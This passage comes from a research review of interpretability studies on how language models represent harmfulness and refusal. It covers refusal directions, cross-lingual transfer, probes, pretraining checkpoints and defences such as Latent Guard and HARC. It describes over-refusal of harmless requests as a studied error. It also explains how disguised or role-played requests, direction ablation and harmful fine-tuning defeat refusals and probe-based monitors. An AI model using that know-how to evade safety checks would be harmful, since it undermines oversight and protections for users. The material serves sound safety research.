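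It is also unclear what the shared features represent. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each feature from the prompts that activated it most, and the labels changed with the dataset. GPT-4 could label the same feature as a sign of harmful public messages in one set of prompts and of requests for an unsupported medium in another. Either the feature responds to something common to both, or the labels are unreliable. The researchers also recorded these features just before the model's reply began, so they may have captured the commitment to decline and missed earlier states that represented the type of request.

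### Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety

Closely matched prompts make it easier to separate a refusal from its reason. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four questions for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one set, the first question asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which the model can't know, and the second asks for the number of a named neighbor in the user's apartment building, which it shouldn't give out. The other two ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The main study tested six models, made up of three chat models and versions of them with extra refusal training. All six declined the first two questions and answered the others.

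For each of the two kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless counterparts from the mean activation on refused questions. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. In two newer models, it was 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma-3-12B). Each direction subtracts its own control questions, so the similarity can't come from a shared benign average. It could still reflect something other than refusal, because in the phone-number example both edits also replace a named individual with an institution.

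The overlap was uneven. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals rely more on a separate assessment of whether the question has an answer.

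They call this process *commit-then-specify* because the model first commits to refusing and then, in its last layers, specifies the grounds. When they translated the final layer's directions into words, the shared direction corresponded to general words of refusal such as "sorry" and "regret". The direction for the difference between the two kinds of refusal separated words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "presently". Both directions affect behavior, since adding either one generally made the models refuse more harmless questions, though the increase was slight in Gemma.

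The name implies that the model refuses first and finds a reason afterward, but the evidence doesn't show this. The lopsided transfer between probes was already present in early layers, so the activations differed by type of refusal well before the last layers. Those layers may only turn this earlier difference into words.

Together, the two studies support the view that refusals share a common control, while the reasons for refusing are stored more separately. Joad and colleagues could change a model's stated reason while it went on refusing, and Son and colleagues found a large component shared across types of refusal alongside smaller ones specific to each type. On this account, a model has separate boundaries for dangerous and unanswerable requests but declines both in largely the same way. Refusals made on command fit this account less well, and even the other types share only part of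 their representation.

### The same refusal in different languages

Translating prompts is another test, because it keeps the reason for refusing and changes almost everything else. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a refusal direction computed in English also controlled refusals in 13 other languages, and that directions computed in several other languages transferred just as well. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) points out that of these languages, only Yoruba clearly had little training data, and the model refused poorly in it. She extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

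The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So the English direction works in all three languages, though not equally well.

The reverse does not hold for every language. Ablating the Belarusian direction ended most refusals in English, while ablating the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on them. This is likely because researchers compute each direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If a model answers nearly all harmful requests in Bashkir, that difference has little to do with refusing. A failed transfer from Bashkir is therefore poor evidence that the model has a separate Bashkir refusal mechanism. Ivanova also used machine-translated prompts, and she was least able to check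 the Bashkir ones.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) covers 23 languages and several model families. Models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plentiful training data, but only 43.9% in languages with little. Yet a harmfulness direction computed from the well-resourced languages separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher on this direction than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. Adding the direction could restore refusals, but the amount needed differed between groups of languages.

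In these languages, then, the models often represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. That would be hard to explain if recognizing harm and deciding to refuse were the same state. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which studies a model built for English and the major Indian languages, reports that at every layer the model's refusal direction is almost perpendicular to its harm-detection direction.

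## Harmfulness is represented separately from refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that a model's recognition that a request is harmful and its decision to refuse are different internal states. The experiments used chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

### Before and after the closing markers

Chat software adds a few markers after a user's request to close the user's turn and start the model's reply. Models read from left to right, so the whole request is available both at its own last token and at the last token of the prompt, which is the final marker. Researchers usually record activations only at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that the closing markers affect how often a model refuses, so they compared the activations at both points.

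They sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. In two of the groups, the model behaved as intended, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They used the average activations of these two groups as reference points. The other two groups contained the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. Arditi and colleagues had filtered out these cases. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.

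Each mistake lies nearer to one reference point or the other. One can measure this with a score,

s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless),

where h is the activation for the request in question and the other terms are the two averages. If activations group by harm, a harmful request that the model answered should have a positive score, and a harmless request that it refused should have a negative one. If they group by what the model is about to do, the signs should be the other way round. Zhao and colleagues found the first pattern at the end of the request and the second at the end of the prompt:

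| Request | At the end of the user's request | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Nearer to refused harmful requests | Nearer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Nearer to answered harmless requests | Nearer to refused harmful requests |

They also checked each closing marker and each of the last three tokens of the request. The last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

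In the bottom row, then, something other than recognized harm seems to cause the refusal.

In a forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers raise another explanation that grouping alone leaves open. The activations at the end of the prompt might still group by harm, with the model sometimes getting the harm wrong. If the model misclassified a harmless request, the request's activations would group with those of harmful requests, and the model would also refuse it. This explanation requires the model to classify the request correctly at the request's last token and then misclassify it a few tokens later. That seems strange, but only an intervention can rule it out.

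### How different the two directions are

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly low value, 0.16, in GPT-OSS-20B, also taking the refusal direction from a later point than the harmfulness direction.

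These figures are less informative than they look, because the harm and refusal directions come from different positions in the prompt. In the same GPT-OSS model, harm and refusal directions from a single token were nearly identical. A low cosine similarity could therefore reflect the difference in position rather than a difference between harm and refusal.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *HARC*. They found the same two directions in five model families, then computed a second pair from activations recorded while the model was writing its reply. The second harmfulness direction was the average activation for harmful replies minus the average for benign ones. The second refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies to the same requests, so the topic of the request could not account for it.

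In the late layers of Llama 3.1, the prompt and reply versions of the harmfulness direction pointed roughly the same way, as did the two versions of the refusal direction, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. If position were responsible for this separation, the prompt and reply versions of each concept should also have pointed in different directions. In the middle layers, however, all four directions lay close to a single axis. Harmfulness and refusal are therefore separate only in part of the network, and a researcher experimenting on the middle layers could easily mistake one for the other.

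Chua and colleagues, who later trained models to activate the two directions together, also examined disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. With some disguises, the harmfulness reading was low at the end of the request but rose once the model began to write the harmful reply. They conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it. This may be too strong, because the reply direction comes from a contrast between harmful and benign text, and a high reading could mean only that the text is about a harmful subject.

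They also found that when a request was disguised by rewording, the harmfulness reading fell and the refusal reading rose, but the model still complied. This is hard to reconcile with any simple account of refusal. If the refusal reading at the end of the prompt determined whether the model refused, the model should have refused these prompts.

Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This fits the finding that different kinds of refusal share a common control, although the reasons for them are represented separately.

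### The reply inversion task

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish the two. This problem arose with the model that called yoga dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues used what they call the *reply inversion task* to separate judging a request harmful from refusing it. In an ordinary chat, both lead to a reply like "I'm sorry". The researchers instead told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the cake harmful should say "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful answer, whereas a model that is merely disposed to refuse should say "No".

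Without steering, the model answers "No". With the harmfulness direction added, it answers "Certainly", and with the refusal direction added, it still answers "No".

The researchers also ran the test on a request to make a bomb. The unsteered model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as expected if the model now represented the request as harmless. Adding the refusal direction also changed the answer to "No".

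Depending on the question, the harmfulness direction can make the model answer "Certainly" or refuse an ordinary request. This is hard to explain as a preference for certain words, because a vector that only made refusal words more likely, or only agreeable ones, would not have both effects. Both would be expected if the direction changes the information about the request's harmfulness that later layers use.

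### Whether "No" reports a judgment

The result for the refusal direction is more ambiguous, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a refusal-like word. The model may keep answering "No" because its judgment is intact, or because the refusal direction produces "No" regardless of that judgment.

The bomb request suggests the second explanation. If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly", but it changed to "No". The vector more likely made the model say "No" regardless of its judgment than convinced it that bombs are harmless. The task therefore shows that the refusal direction doesn't make a request seem more harmful. Zhao and colleagues say the model's judgment generally stays the same, but the task doesn't show that.

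A reader of the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that a true refusal would be declining to answer the question, and "No" answers it. If so, the refusal direction had not caused a refusal, and its name would be in doubt. One of the researchers replied that the prompt allowed only two answers and that "refusal direction" describes a function. The direction makes the model produce words that mean refusal, and the specific words depend on the context. The researcher added that without the two fixed answers, a steered model may sometimes ignore the question and decline, and at other times say something like "No".

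If this reply is right, the refusal direction is fairly shallow, close to the choice of words, and it remains open whether models have any general concept of declining to answer. This doesn't weaken the case for a separate harmfulness direction, which depends on the change from "No" to "Certainly".

### Repeating the test on newer models

Reblitz-Richardson repeated parts of this work in 2026. For the harm direction, the replication used pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite intent, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's funds honestly. Such pairs remove many of the differences in phrasing between typical sets of harmful and harmless prompts.

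In GPT-OSS-20B, this direction separated harmful from harmless requests with a *sensitivity*, or d′, of 5.01. Sensitivity is the distance between two averages measured in standard deviations:

d′ = (average harmful reading − average harmless reading) / standard deviation.

If the readings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages lies about 2.5 standard deviations from each and would misclassify about 6 requests in 1,000. This is very good separation, but it was measured on clear cases, not borderline requests.

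The reply inversion results were weaker. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of the judgments of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It initially reversed 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but this result did not hold under a better control.

Researchers who steer a model need to compare the direction they are studying with a random one of the same length, because any large enough vector can disturb the model and change some of its answers. When Reblitz-Richardson made this comparison in Llama, the harm direction reversed no judgments and pushed the replies toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on the Qwen result.

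Steering has had the opposite of its intended effect elsewhere too. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that detect a concept well but suppress it when added, or promote it when subtracted. The Llama result may be another such case, in which the model represents harm but the steering vector does not engage that representation as expected. Alternatively, this direction may play no part in the model's stated judgments. Either way, the evidence that models recognize harm separately from refusing is now broader than the evidence that changing this one direction changes their judgments.

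### A detector built on the harm reading

If a model still represents a request as harmful after a jailbreak gets it to answer, its activations can be used to detect the request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful if the model's activation for it is closer to the group of activations for harmful requests than to the group for harmless ones. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that developers use to screen requests.

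Latent Guard's largest reported advantage over Llama Guard 3 was on harmful requests that used persuasive arguments, all of which had succeeded in getting an answer from the model. With Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% of them and Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. A detector that labeled everything harmful would score 100% on this test, so the figure means little without a test on harmless requests. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, recognizing many as harmless. On other kinds of jailbreak, its advantage over Llama Guard was smaller or absent.

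These results support the claim that models represent harm separately from refusal, since the detector identifies harm correctly in the cases where the model's behavior is wrong. The harm signal also largely survives fine-tuning that makes a model accept harmful requests. But several experiments with harm probes suggest that the detector could easily be tracking something simpler than harm.

### Probes that learn phrasing

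Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections they were trained on, but often failed on prompts from other collections. One Llama 3.1 probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and some probes detected almost none of those requests.

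Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to a language model. It did nearly as well on the original collections, usually with more than 95% accuracy. High accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for harm should label the new versions benign, but these probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the form that harmful requests tend to have in these collections. They had also learned vocabulary, because they flagged as malicious 40% to 80% of safe requests with alarming words, such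 as one about killing a Python process.

This is strong evidence that the probes don't detect harm, but weaker evidence that the models don't represent it. In the training prompts, phrasing and harm coincided almost perfectly, so a probe could succeed by using either, and it used the easier one. The model might also represent harm in a form that this training didn't lead the probe to detect. No model refuses to explain how to make bread, so these errors also can't come from the probes detecting refusal instead of harm.

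This objection applies less to the mistakes that Zhao and colleagues studied. Harmless requests that a chat model refuses probably tend to sound harmful, yet their activations at the end of the request were closer to those of other harmless requests than to those of harmful ones. A direction that tracked only alarming words would have placed them closer to the harmful requests. However, the two reference points came from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, which differ in phrasing as well as in harm, so the harmfulness direction may partly reflect phrasing.

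Training on more varied data helps probes generalize. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 benchmarks and tested each probe on a benchmark left out of its training. They measured how often a probe ranks a malicious prompt above a benign one, where guessing would give 50%. On HarmBench, a Llama 3.1 probe scored 81%. This is far higher than the accuracy of the probes in *False Sense of Security*, although part of the difference may come from the measure. A probe can rank prompts fairly well and still have low accuracy on a new collection because its threshold is in the wrong place.

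David and Fomin improved the ranking by adding an instruction after the user's text to classify the request. The Llama probe's score on HarmBench rose to 91%, though the average gain across benchmarks was at most about 4 points. In Llama and Gemma, the instruction worked about as well when the classes were just "A" and "B", with no explanation of what the letters meant. Being told to classify seems to make the difference between the two kinds of prompt easier for a probe to detect, whatever the classes are.

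The models also differed in whether they represented malicious prompts from different sources similarly. Without the added instruction to classify, probes trained on some sources and tested on another scored 93% in Llama and 96% in Qwen, but only 74% in Gemma. With the instruction, the score in Gemma rose to 93%. So Llama and Qwen appear to represent malicious prompts along a common axis by default, while Gemma does so mainly when given the instruction. David and Fomin don't claim that this axis is harmfulness itself.

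### Harm that fades before the last token

Even a good probe can miss harm if it reads the wrong token position. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the final token of plain harmful and benign prompts, then hid other harmful requests inside role play and similar framing. In the three models tested, the probes caught about 95% of the plain requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests in disguise. They also flagged 23% to 36% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of the disguised requests but also caused even more false alarms.

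For some of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original harmful request within the surrounding text. In every such case, the probe gave a high reading at the request and a low one by the end of the prompt. The model seems to detect the harmful request but not retain that information as it processes the rest of the prompt.

When Doda scored each prompt by its highest reading at any point, the probe flagged every disguised harmful request, but also every safe prompt. A high reading partway through a prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model has recognized harm.

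How the activations changed over the prompt was more informative. Doda fitted one statistical model to the activation sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to those from benign prompts, then checked which model fitted a new prompt better. This caught 90% to 95% of the disguised requests that the original probe had missed, and flagged only 6% to 15% of the safe prompts. The activations still contained information about harmfulness, but not in a form that a final-token probe could use.

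This also limits what one can infer from the last token of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues found their harmfulness direction. The harmful part of a plain request usually ends at or just before that token. When the harmful part is in the middle of a long prompt, the last token may be a poor place to measure harmfulness, and a low reading there does not mean that the model never represented the harm.

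### Directions that a model may not use

A probe can also find real information that has little effect on what the model does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared two probes for refusals due to ignorance, one fitted to activations before a rescaling step and the other to activations after it. Both detected these refusals equally well, but one probe's direction had only half the causal effect of the other's. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a larger gap for a direction in Gemma that represents whether the outcome of a bet is final or exists only on paper. Strong steering along this direction raised the share of answers that called an outcome final only from 14% to 20%, and the model's accuracy on the question stayed close to chance.

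Harm directions can have this problem too. Using 42 pairs of matched requests in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson patched parts of one request's activations into the run of the other to measure how much of the effect on the refusal reading each part reproduced on its own. Among the main components that distinguish moral from neutral text, the one most aligned with harm accounted for the most variation in the activations. It reproduced only 3% of the effect, so the model made almost no use of it when deciding whether to refuse.

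The harm direction itself reproduced about 33%. The inert component had a cosine of only 0.35 with it, so the two vectors are quite different, and the component's inertness does not imply that the harm direction is inert. But it does mean that a direction's effect has to be tested, because it cannot be inferred from the direction's resemblance to harm or the amount of variation it explains.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports such a test in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Ablating a harm direction substantially reduced refusals, but the replies stayed coherent. A harm direction can affect whether a model refuses, but this experiment can't show that the effect comes from changing the model's assessment of harm. If the direction came from layers where harm and refusal share an axis, removing it would also remove the refusal direction. A reply inversion test on the same ablated models could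 help distinguish these explanations, since a model that had only lost its tendency to refuse should still answer that a bomb could cause harm.

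## How training produces these representations

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, it may learn them at different stages of training. Pretraining text contains a great deal about crimes, poisons and their victims, so a model could plausibly learn what is harmful during pretraining. It might learn to decline only in post-training, where safety examples are a small part of the data. Researchers can test this on models whose developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of the model from different points in training. The Olmo models, from the research institute Ai2, are the main examples.

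### Moral content and refusal in Olmo 3

Reblitz-Richardson studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 25 checkpoints, from early pretraining to the end of post-training. Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's activations on moral and neutral texts to find how it represents moral content. The texts came from three collections, which contained short stories, fables and everyday statements. In a typical pair, a woman returns extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake in one text and counts her change in the other. For each collection, the difference between the mean activations on the moral and neutral texts gave one direction, and the three directions together span a *moral subspace*.

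This subspace formed early. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity with its form at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and it rose to 0.999 as pretraining finished. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning left the subspace almost unchanged after that.

The refusal direction developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed it in the finished model and looked for a precursor in the base model, using the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests. The directions from the two models had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. That is still above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070. Noise can't explain the low similarity, because directions computed from different halves of the prompts were nearly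 identical.

| | Similarity to its own form at the end of pretraining | Similarity between base and finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace | Rose from 0.869 to 0.999 | About 0.76 |
| Refusal direction or its precursor | Rose from 0.93 to 1.0 over 13 late checkpoints | 0.155 |

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts a similarity of 0.999 with one of 0.155, but the first compares two points within pretraining and the second spans post-training. Comparing 0.76 with 0.155 is fairer, and the difference is still large. The precursor also became stable late in pretraining but moved no closer to the eventual refusal direction. Their similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so more pretraining of the same kind would probably not have turned the precursor into the refusal direction.

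These results suggest that the model learns about right and wrong during pretraining, while post-training builds most of the refusal decision. If so, the model has already learned that poison hurts people, and safety training only has to teach it to decline requests that involve that kind of harm. This may be why relatively few examples are enough.

But the comparison has a weakness. Reblitz-Richardson measured moral content from activations at the words of each text, but refusal from activations at the markers that end a user's turn in a chat. A base model has seen little text in that format, so post-training might greatly change its activations at those markers regardless of what they represent.

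*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found a similar contrast in other models, using truth instead of morality. In Llama 3.1, post-training barely changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it changed the refusal direction a lot. Adding the base model's refusal direction to Meta's chat model made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding the chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse 100%.

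In another model built from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone, the base direction worked much better, making the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Yet ablating it left the model's refusals of harmful requests unchanged, so those refusals did not depend on it. Directions from finished chat models can also make base models refuse. Parts of the mechanism that turns such a direction into a refusal must therefore exist before post-training, even if the finished model uses a mostly new direction.

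Base models may differ in how much of a precursor to the refusal direction they contain. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found no working refusal direction in the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model, which hardly refused anything. A working direction was present after supervised fine-tuning, and the directions at later training stages closely resembled it.

### Harmfulness directions during pretraining

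A text can have moral content without involving a dangerous request, as a story about returning extra change does. In Olmo 3, the moral subspace overlaps only moderately with the harm direction, so the stability of the moral subspace is indirect evidence about the harm direction.

Maruyama and Pace studied harm directly in a 2026 forum report, using 39 checkpoints of the same Olmo 3 model. At each checkpoint they computed a difference in means between harmful prompts and everyday instructions for each of seven categories of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations.

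When used as probes, these directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. The probes must have been using differences in vocabulary, which are present even in an untrained network's activations. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, early scores in some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. On prompts that kept the structure of harmful requests but replaced the harmful content, the untrained model scored near chance and later checkpoints did better. That improvement is much better evidence that pretraining teaches a model something about harm. The results also cast doubt on Reblitz-Richardson's finding that a probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, since easy word cues could produce the same result.

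The harmfulness directions changed gradually within each stage of training and more sharply between stages. The largest change came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, when the moral subspace also rotated. All seven categories changed together, which suggests that fine-tuning reorganizes the activations generally rather than changing how each kind of harm is represented. A general rotation might explain some of the difference between the refusal direction and its precursor. But a rotation of about 40 degrees would leave their cosine similarity near 0.76, so most of the difference must have another cause.

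Maruyama and Pace also added directions from six checkpoints to the finished model. The earliest ones mostly produced incoherent text. Directions from about 100,000 steps onward raised the refusal rate modestly, and those from post-training raised it far more. A direction the model learned before it became an assistant can therefore affect whether the assistant refuses. This would be expected if post-training connected a new refusal decision to an older representation of harm.

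The experiment doesn't fully establish that connection, because Maruyama and Pace measured refusals rather than judgments of harm, and a direction from late pretraining could include the base model's weak tendency to refuse as well as information about harm. Subtracting a harmfulness direction also lowered refusals only a little, even though adding one could make the model refuse nearly everything, so harm is probably not the only thing that triggers refusals.

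### What refusals inherit from a pretraining run

Even if safety training builds the refusal decision, pretraining may influence which requests trigger it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this with 150 small models. They pretrained three base models on each of 25 data mixtures, then made two versions of each base model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests.

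Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. For models from different runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used different safety data with three of the base models.

The random seed, which fixes a model's starting values and the order of its data, doesn't explain the result. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed. Models derived from the repeat matched those derived from the original only slightly better than models from an unrelated run did. Small differences in computation during a long run apparently cause otherwise identical models to develop differently, and safety training doesn't erase the differences.

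This finding concerns which requests a model refuses, and the experiments on directions provide little evidence about that. Two models may both inherit a representation of harm and both learn to refuse, yet fail on different requests because of chance differences in pretraining. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, though, and the correlation of 0.811 means that largely the same requests were hard to refuse across separate runs. The two rounds of safety training differed only in the order of examples, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of safety data matters less than the pretraining run. The pretraining data had the largest effect on how often a model failed overall, as opposed to which requests it failed on.

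Pretraining can also affect how well refusals survive later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose final part of pretraining contained either safety material or ordinary web text. After supervised fine-tuning, the model that had seen safety material refused no more than the other. Preference tuning then reduced refusals in both models, but less in the one that had seen safety material. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) likewise found that the timing of safety material in pretraining affected how safe a model remained after later training on mathematics. A refusal test given after supervised fine-tuning would miss such differences.

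### Why refusal occupies few dimensions

In many models, a single direction in the activations can control refusal, even though people ask for dangerous help in many different ways. Labunets attributes this to the refusals in the training data, which tend to open with the same few words.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give a high probability to each word of the example reply. Suppose the reply to a harmful request should begin with the word r. The training error on that first word is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability the model currently gives it. At the last layer, the error rises fastest when the activation moves in the direction

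g = (average word vector) − w_r.

Here w_r is the vector that the model uses to score the word r, and the average includes every word in the vocabulary, weighted by its current probability. Training reduces the error, so it pushes the activation the opposite way, toward w_r and away from the words the model would otherwise have used. If every refusal begins with "I", then w_r is the same for requests about malware, poison and fraud, so training pushes all their activations toward the same vector, whatever else the requests have in common.

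Labunets measures how concentrated a set of such pushes is with its *stable rank*. This is the total of their squared lengths, divided by the share of that total that lies along the single strongest direction. Two pushes of (1, 0) have a stable rank of 2/2 = 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a stable rank of 2/1 = 2. For the opening words themselves, the stable rank is

1 / (share of refusals that use the most common opening).

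The measure is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 16 if they use 16 openings equally often. If half of them begin with "I", it is 2, no matter how varied the rest are.

The argument so far covers only the last layer, and training changes a model's activations indirectly, through its parameters. Labunets therefore measured how activations in the finished Olmo 2 chat model shifted after a small training step on its refusals. The average shift was roughly along the refusal direction, while training steps on random English words produced shifts the other way. The shifts had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, close to that of the activations on refused prompts. The match was only partial in the middle layers, where the main axis of the shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Labunets also reconstructed this process from the finished model and did not observe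 the original safety training.

Labunets tested the cause more directly by fine-tuning versions of a model on 40 harmless chemistry questions, paired with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Training continued until each version refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations on these questions spread over more dimensions, and ablating a single direction stopped fewer refusals. Every version used the same questions, so differences in their content can't explain this.

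The experiment tested only one small chat model, which could already refuse, so the new refusals may have partly reused its existing refusal direction. Still, the result is good evidence that the form of the training replies can shape the geometry of refusal. It also fits the earlier suspicion that the refusal direction is closely tied to word choice, because the proposed mechanism involves only the first word. Low dimensionality is therefore weak evidence that a model has one unified concept of what it should decline.

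Other training methods produce different geometries. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that left several working refusal directions in each of three Llama and Gemma models. In each trained model, two or three of these directions were each enough to make it refuse more than 90% of harmless requests.

### Training harm and refusal to move together

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for the words of its reply and does not require its internal harmfulness and refusal readings to agree. Chua and colleagues developed a method, HARC, that trains on those readings. When a request is disguised, the harmfulness reading rises late, after the model has begun to answer, and they wanted to make use of that rise. With some disguises, the refusal reading also rose during the answer, but the models kept writing. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal comes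 too late to change a reply already under way.

HARC takes two readings from each prompt. One is the cosine similarity a between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and the other is the cosine similarity b between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. On a harmful prompt, training reduces

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b),

where m is a target value. If m were 0.5 and a model had a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the first term would be 0 and the second 0.4, so training would raise only the refusal reading. On a harmless prompt, training reduces max(0, a) + max(0, b), which pushes both readings down to zero or below. HARC does the same with readings from the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains the model on ordinary refusals and penalizes changes to its answers to harmless prompts.

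Training links a and b by raising both on harmful prompts and lowering both on harmless ones, although no term compares the two. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more similar in the layers HARC trained and in the layers after them.

HARC also made the models answer fewer disguised harmful requests. Across four kinds of disguise, the share answered fell from 43% to 9% in Llama 3.1 and from 63% to 13% in Qwen 2.5. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts reduced these shares to 16% and 26%, but it also made the models refuse many more harmless prompts that sound dangerous. HARC reduced refusals of such prompts from 11% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9% to 2.6% in Qwen. Some of HARC's advantage may come from its penalty on changed answers, which the supervised fine-tuning lacked, rather than from linking the two directions.

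On average, training on the prompt readings alone or the reply readings alone reduced harmful answers about as much as training on both. The main benefit of using both was fewer refusals of harmless prompts. So training can use recognition during the reply, but these results don't show that a model needs it to resist most disguises.

HARC worked least well against a disguise that the models processed much like a harmless prompt. Chua and colleagues explain that the method can strengthen an existing harm signal but can't create one. This fits the distinction between the knowledge of harm a model inherits and the decision to refuse that training builds, because training could tie refusal to harm only where the model already represented the harm. They also found that further training on harmful examples could undo the link between harm and refusal.

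### When later training moves the refusal directions

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a new task, and this can weaken its refusals. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) examined how fine-tuning on a few harmful examples affects a model's refusal cone. In Llama 3.1, activations on harmful prompts moved away from the original cone. The cone recomputed from the fine-tuned model had also moved. Both changes grew as the model complied with more harmful requests.

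These trends alone don't show that the movement caused the loss of refusals, so Asif and Amiri tried to prevent the movement. Their method leaves the model's parameters fixed and learns small edits to its activations. It penalizes the squared length of the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions. If an activation had two entries and only the first controlled refusal, an edit of (0.3, 0.8) would incur a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, and the second entry could change without penalty.

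After ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama refused 25% to 31% of harmful requests on three tests. With the penalty, it refused 98% to 99%. The same kind of activation editing without the penalty also damaged the refusal directions, which suggests that the penalty explains the higher refusal rate. But the model trained with the penalty did worse on ordinary tasks. It solved 67% of school mathematics problems, compared with 76% after ordinary fine-tuning. The refusal directions may also carry information that other tasks use, or the penalty may restrict learning more broadly than intended.

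## What the decision to refuse depends on

Models sometimes represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, as happened with harmful requests in languages with little training data. The decision to refuse may therefore depend on only part of what the model represents about the request, or on something else, such as the role the model is playing. To find out, researchers change one piece of that information at a time and see whether the decision changes.

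### Swapping activations between matched requests

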